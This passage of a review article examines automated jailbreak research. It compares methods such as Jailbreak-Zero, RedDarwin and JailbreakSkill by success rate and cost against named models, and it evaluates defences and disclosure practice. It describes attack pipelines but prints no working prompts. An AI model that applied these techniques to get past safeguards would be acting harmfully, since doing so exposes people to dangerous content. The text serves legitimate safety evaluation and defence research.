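For Kimi-Code, published knowledge and evolution each added five successful requests at the ten-query limit. Either gain alone could be due to chance, but the total rise from five to 15 very probably isn't. Evolution helped most clearly on the first query, where the original methods seem not to have helped. Grok-Build gained less from the same collection of methods, and its results don't distinguish the original methods from the evolved ones.

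Both experiments indicate that new techniques can improve a tester's results more than choosing better among old ones, but they don't show that evolution is the cheapest way to achieve this. *AutoRISE* cost about $41 in API fees for 579 jailbreaks on four moderately resistant models (roughly 7 cents each) and about $75 for 258 jailbreaks on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini (roughly 29 cents each). Judging responses accounted for more than half the cost of each run.

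### Doing without stored strategies

Jailbreak-Zero gives its attacker model no human strategies and replaces step-by-step rewriting with many independent tries. For each of 200 HarmBench requests, Hu and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B write 1,000 prompts from a short instruction. Two small open models each answered every prompt five times, and a classifier counted how many of the ten responses were harmful. The researchers then sent the 30 prompts with the highest counts to the target model and counted the attack as successful if at least one worked.

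Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 99.5% of requests against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It sent the target at most 30 queries per request, but small models had to produce 10,000 responses first, so the method looks efficient only if the tester leaves those responses out of the count.

Hu and colleagues also ran a comparison that gave each method the same attacker model and the same number of attacker calls. Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 98.0% of requests against GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo on 91.0% and PAIR on 56.5%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 92.0%, 37.5% and 28.0%. Matching the number of tokens instead gave similar results, except that PAIR did worse. Neither comparison matched the number of queries to the target.

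The best evidence against human strategies comes from a smaller experiment in which Hu and colleagues replaced their own instructions with PAIR's persuasion-based ones. They also tried a weaker attacker, Vicuna 13B. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

| Attacker and instructions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, no strategies | 99.5 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, PAIR's instructions | 99.5 | 96.5 |
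| Vicuna 13B, no strategies | 82.0 | 30.5 |
| Vicuna 13B, PAIR's instructions | 80.5 | 33.0 |

PAIR's instructions made almost no difference, while the choice of attacker model changed the result on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 65 points. Gemma presumably learned many ways to recast a request during its general training. In a published example, it plans its own strategy before writing the prompt. Jailbreak-Zero therefore uses no knowledge store, but it still depends on what the attacker model has learned.

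However, PAIR's instructions are a poor substitute for a store of known techniques. They are the same for every request and describe only a few ideas, whereas JailExpert and JailbreakSkill can look up techniques that have worked on a particular model. A stronger test would be to give Gemma a store like theirs and keep everything else the same.

Jailbreak-Zero can also learn from experience through fine-tuning, which stores the lessons in the model's weights rather than in a knowledge store. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues gave Gemma only the description of a harm category and counted a prompt as successful if Llama 3.1 8B gave five unsafe responses out of five. Fine-tuning Gemma on its earlier successes and failures raised the average ASR from 21.1% to 48.4%, and the average number of distinct topics per category from 196 to 321.

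The approach did much less well on GPT-5. It succeeded on 14% of requests at the minimal reasoning setting and 23% at the low setting. It never succeeded at the medium setting, because the interface rejected most of the prompts before the model answered. The prompts had worked on two small open models and may not have suited GPT-5. Mastermind, which uses stored strategies and several turns of conversation, succeeded on 60% in a separate study. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the stored strategies, but they suggest that large numbers of independent tries are not enough against a better-defended model.

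### Results on recent models

Of the five studies, Ma and colleagues tested the most recent models. With ten queries per request, the combination of Kimi-Code and the full RedDarwin collection succeeded on 100% of 50 requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Against GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, it had a higher success rate with one query than TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo or JailbreakSkill did with ten. It also found an average of 2.6 different methods that worked on each request.

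The result is impressive, but it compares a coding agent that can write new code during the attack with methods that follow a set procedure. The agent's general ability doesn't fully explain the result, since Kimi-Code without stored methods solved only five of 20 requests against Gemini 3.8 Flash. There is no such control for the other two models. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been easier to jailbreak because RedDarwin had evolved its methods against GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family.

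GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, so a perfect score on these requests doesn't mean that the model will help with every request. Developers put their strongest protections around such subjects, and a general test set mostly measures weaker protections.

None of the five studies tested GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any version of Claude Fable. Franco's tests on Claude Fable 5.1 are a limited substitute. In those tests, one-shot persuasion and TAP each succeeded on fewer than one request in ten.

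### Whether the answers are useful

A successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily produce useful information. Wang and colleagues illustrate JailExpert with a weapon-design request on which the other methods failed. GPT-4 answered with a piece of fiction that mentions obtaining military parts, adding a guidance system and disguising the result, but contains no design or method that anyone could follow.

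Wen and colleagues tried to measure the quality of answers as well as their number. They used a score from StrongREJECT,

H = (1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is. An answer that scores 4 on both gets 0.75. With 30 queries, JailbreakSkill averaged 0.856 on AdvBench and 0.756 on HarmBench, compared with 0.773 and 0.554 for TAP. Its answers were therefore rated as more harmful than TAP's even on AdvBench, where the two had almost the same ASR.

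But neither c nor s measures whether an answer is correct. A confident answer full of invented details, like those Yan, Sun and colleagues warned about, could get the maximum score of 1. The instructions also tell the judge to choose the higher rating when in doubt. The same rubric produced the many false successes in the check by *AutoRISE*.

A strict ASR can also understate harm because it ignores partial help. Against GLM 5.2, one of JailbreakSkill's evolved skills succeeded on only 3.0% of requests but had an average harmfulness score of 0.744. The main judge gave 57 of the 67 responses a 3 or 4 out of five, so GLM 5.2 often gave specific information without doing everything the request asked. Another skill succeeded on 23.9% of requests but averaged only 0.625. Which skill is the better attack depends on how much harm a partial answer could do, which varies by subject.

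The human checks in these studies don't establish whether the successful attacks produce dangerous information. They compare a judge's verdicts with people's opinions of the same text, and a plausible answer can fool a person without specialist knowledge as easily as it can fool a model. Chemists, doctors or security specialists would have to check the answers for accuracy.

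## Using generated prompts to improve defences

A prompt that gets past a model's refusals is also an example of what the model should learn to refuse. Developers can add such prompts to the model's safety training, or use them to train a separate guard model, which reads each prompt and blocks the harmful ones. They can also give the defence its own knowledge store. Any of these defences can let attacks through or block harmless requests, and some studies measure only the first kind of failure.

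### Safety fine-tuning

Zheng and colleagues tested whether StealthGraph's prompts make good training data. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to follow ordinary instructions, then fine-tuned copies on 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Each copy's prompts came from a different source, named in the column headings below. The figures are ASR in percent.

| Test prompts | No safety tuning | AdvBench | Do-Not-Answer | StealthGraph, plain | StealthGraph, rewritten |
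|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulQA | 63.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
| CatQA | 65.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| HEx-PHI | 77.0 | 16.0 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 24.5 |
| StealthGraph, rewritten | 79.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.5 | – |
| StealthGraph, already successful | 90.0 | 55.5 | 66.0 | 25.0 | 12.0 |

On the three general test sets in the top rows, StealthGraph's data has no clear advantage. The copy trained on AdvBench and the copy trained on StealthGraph's plain prompts each average about 11%, and the copy trained on its rewritten prompts averages 15%. The large gains appear only on StealthGraph's own rewritten prompts.

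Those test prompts come from the same pipeline as the training data, so they share its subjects, harm categories and rewriting model. Some may be versions of requests in the training data. Training on StealthGraph's plain prompts cut the ASR of the already successful prompts to 25%, less than half the figure for AdvBench, even though the model saw no disguised prompts during that training. Familiarity with the subjects may therefore explain much of the gain. A test on specialist prompts from another source, such as TRIDENT, would show whether the protection extends beyond StealthGraph.

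The experiment is also weak evidence about commercial models, because the starting model complied with most harmful requests. Adding refusals to such a model is much easier than improving one that already refuses nearly everything.

Zheng and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, which may have increased. Xue and colleagues traced over-refusal to innocent phrases in harmful training queries, and StealthGraph's rewritten prompts consist largely of innocent specialist phrases. A model that learns to refuse the food policy question described earlier may also refuse a political scientist who asks it in good faith. General ability fell whichever safety data the researchers used, with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, dropping from 49.8% to between 42.7% and 43.6%.

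### A guard that trains against its attacker

DARWIN trains a guard model and leaves the target unchanged. Qi and colleagues started from Qwen3Guard, an existing guard with 8 billion parameters, and trained it for 20 rounds while the attacker's pool of strategies grew from 50 to 200. Each round has five steps:

1. The program draws plain harmful prompts from one public collection and harmless ones from another.
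2. The attacker disguises both kinds. It makes up to 20 attempts on each prompt and stops when the guard gets the label wrong, either by passing a harmful prompt or by blocking a harmless one.
3. Another model discards any disguised prompt that no longer asks for the same thing.
4. The guard trains on the disguised prompts together with the plain originals.
5. The attacker uses the guard's decisions to update its strategies for the next round.

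For each pair of prompts, training reduces the loss

L = −ln p(correct label | disguised prompt) − ln p(correct label | plain prompt)

Suppose the guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for the plain prompt but only 0.10 for the disguised one. The two terms are about 0.05 and 2.30, so nearly all the correction comes from the disguised prompt. The plain term keeps training from making the guard worse on ordinary wording.

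Nine tenths of the 500 prompts in each round are harmless. If only the harmful ones were disguised, the guard could learn to block anything that looked disguised. Qi and colleagues tested this on a set of harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark. The full guard passed 80% of these requests, although it passed nearly all ordinary exam-style questions. The 80% fell to 59% when the researchers left the harmless training prompts undisguised, and to 25% when they removed those prompts.

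The next table shows unsafe recall, the share of harmful prompts that a guard blocks, averaged over nine test sets.

| Training method | Unsafe recall (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, before this training | 84.7 |
| Fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6 |
| New attacks each round, fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3 |
| New attacks each round, fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5 |
| Growing pool, no feedback from the guard | 91.7 |
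| DARWIN | 95.0 |

About half of the improvement came from training on a fixed set of attacks, which is much simpler than generating attacks against the current guard. Generating those attacks improved the guard further. The researchers list only one random seed, so a repeat run could change the order of the middle rows. The pool that grew without feedback did slightly worse than a fixed pool of 200, so a growing pool seems to help only if the attacker gets feedback on where the guard is weak.

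### Knowledge on the defender's side

Defences can also use outside knowledge. *KG-DF* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that retrieves a warning from a knowledge graph before the target answers. GPT-3.5 built the graph by writing sentences about 16 kinds of harm and 15 ordinary subjects, then reducing them to triples. When a prompt arrives, GPT-3.5 extracts keywords for what the user wants, and the program finds the triples with the closest embeddings and adds them to the prompt as a warning. The target must restate the warning as a sentence, then decide whether the request conflicts with it, and answer only if there is no conflict.

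On GPT-4, KG-DF cut PAIR's success rate from 34% to 0% and TAP's from 20% to 0%. It wrongly flagged 4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set that tests for over-refusal. But a fixed reminder to follow safety guidelines, with no graph, cut the same two success rates to 4% and 2%, with 7% of the XSTest prompts wrongly flagged. The graph had a clearer advantage on Vicuna 7B, where PAIR succeeded 6% of the time against KG-DF and 18% against the reminder. KG-DF was also slower, taking 7.1 seconds per prompt in a test on open models, compared with 2.5 for the reminder.

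Instructing the model to judge the request first may matter more than giving it the knowledge. Without that instruction, the attack success rate was 13% when the triples were attached as they were and 11% when they were first turned into a sentence. Only the version with the instruction reached 0%. In the published example, the request concerns a government agency and the retrieved warning concerns a company's network, so even a loosely related warning may be enough. Testing the same instruction without a retrieved warning would show what the knowledge graph contributes.

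The three attacks in the study date from 2023, and the researchers don't describe an attacker who adapts to the defence. Such an attacker could target the keyword step, because a prompt that yields harmless keywords will retrieve a warning about something harmless.

Causal Analyst instead tries to remove the disguise from a jailbreak prompt. In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful requests and tried each combination on seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts. They labelled each prompt with 37 readable features, such as its length and the number of steps in the task, and each response by type. They then used a neural network to learn a graph linking features to response types, and they treat the features linked directly to harmful answers as causes.

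The evidence for causation is weaker than the total of 35,000 attempts might suggest, because most of the features are properties of the template, leaving only about 100 distinct combinations to learn from. As a check, Pan and colleagues shuffled the data, and the number of links in the graph fell from 213 to 78. Shuffling also destroys non-causal correlations, so the drop shows that the graph reflects patterns in the data, but not that those patterns are causal.

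A better test is to change a feature and measure the effect. The researchers trained a model to rewrite failed prompts to strengthen one of the supposed causes. On their own data, this raised the ASR on a Qwen model from 23.7% to 28.0%, while padding the prompts to a similar length raised it to at most 24.7%. On Llama 3, the rise was less than one point. Some features seem to have an effect, but it is small on these prompts.

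For defence, another model receives the disguised prompt and the graph, and writes out the user's underlying request for a safety filter to read. Its output shared more words with the correct request than a similar model's output did without the graph, scoring 21.7 out of 100 compared with 16.2. With this step in place, the strengthened attacks succeeded 5% of the time on the researchers' own data. Pan and colleagues don't report how often attacks succeeded against the version without the graph, so the benefit may come mostly from extracting the request at all. They also say the method should reduce wrongful blocking of harmless prompts, but they don't report how often harmless prompts were blocked.

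### Protection against new strategies

A defence that recognises only the strategies it trained on will soon be out of date. Qi and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They grouped attacks into families by mechanism instead of wording, and kept some families out of both the attacker's evolution and the guard's training. They used 30 strategies from the held-out families to disguise 100 requests, and gave the same prompts to guards saved at different stages.

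When tested on prompts that used new strategies, the guard saved when the pool had 50 strategies passed 54% as safe, and the guard saved at 200 strategies passed 26%. A guard trained only on the original 50 strategies passed 49%, so more training on the same strategies hardly helped with new ones. When the pool grew without feedback from the guard, the guard passed 38%. Training on known strategies can therefore protect against unfamiliar ones if the known ones are varied and aimed at the guard's current weaknesses.

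The remaining 26% is still a serious gap. These prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can try again after each failure. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance of getting past the guard, at least one in ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time, although the target model might still refuse the prompt.

The results in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) suggest that a defence may need no examples of jailbreaks. The paper describes a method that selects and rescales attention heads, the parts of a model that relate the words of a text to one another. Trained only on plain harmful requests, the method rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding handwritten jailbreaks and strings from Greedy Coordinate Gradient to the training data raised this to 96.6%. The over-refusal rate was about 10% either way. This fits StealthGraph's finding that training on plain prompts gave considerable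 protection against rewritten ones.

However, high scores against familiar attack methods can be misleading. Lifelong Safety Alignment (LSA), like MAGIC, trains a model against an attacker that improves alongside it. When Qi and colleagues used DARWIN to attack the released models, it succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests against three versions of MAGIC and 92% against LSA, with at most 60 queries per request. Learning to resist the attackers used in training gave these models little protection against one with different strategies.

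OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by using many opponents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it used for the main reinforcement learning of recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red learns by playing against a range of defender models, which earn rewards for resisting an attack and finishing their original task. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. With nine defenders, it found attacks that worked on one defender but often failed on the others. GPT-Red keeps what it learns in its weights, not in a knowledge store.

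The main results concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while working for someone else. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld some datasets and all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with access to files and tools. In these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks. In a separate exercise based on a 2025 contest, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time, and GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks people had written for the contest. The protection extends beyond the training examples, but it is much weaker in some settings than in others.

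Training a model on generated prompt injections may not protect it against other kinds of attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injection, where the user writes the attack (The Hacker News, 2026). Yet a coding agent using RedDarwin's methods got harmful answers from GPT-5.6 Sol on all 50 test requests. GPT-Red can also practise jailbreaks of that kind, but Wallace and colleagues describe training GPT-5.6 on its prompt injections.

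### Release and disclosure

Better attacks make better training data, but publishing them also gives them to people who want to misuse a model. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) acknowledges that jailbreak research can help attackers as well as defenders, but makes the usual argument for publishing it, that developers can't build robust safeguards without understanding how models fail.

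Outside testers have another reason to want open stores. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that it spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics card (about 80 years) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. A university group can't repeat such a search, but it can start from strategies that others have already found.

Qi and colleagues released DARWIN's attack code, all 200 strategies and the trained guard, so anyone can check their results or put the guard in front of another model. But DARWIN's attacker model was Mistral 7B, a small open model, so a person who downloads the strategies needs little computing power to use them. The guard protects only products whose developers install it, while attackers can try the strategies on any model.

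Withholding part of the material may achieve little if the rest is public. Zheng and colleagues printed simplified versions of some prompt templates to limit misuse, but they also released StealthGraph's code and datasets. Neither their ethics statement nor DARWIN's mentions warning the developers of the tested models before publication.

OpenAI has kept its attacker, GPT-Red, as an internal model, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks*. This keeps a powerful tool away from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning GPT-Red's tests of GPT-5.6's resistance. OpenAI does pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), it offered $25,000 in April 2026 for the first universal jailbreak in a bounty programme, with a non-disclosure agreement covering the prompts, the model's answers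 and the findings. As a result, other developers whose models have the same weakness may not learn about it.

A staged release would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could publish the guard and the success rates immediately, send the strategies to the affected developers, and release the strategies more widely after a delay. The delay would give developers time to train on them, though DARWIN's results on unseen attacks suggest that such training would not stop every attack.
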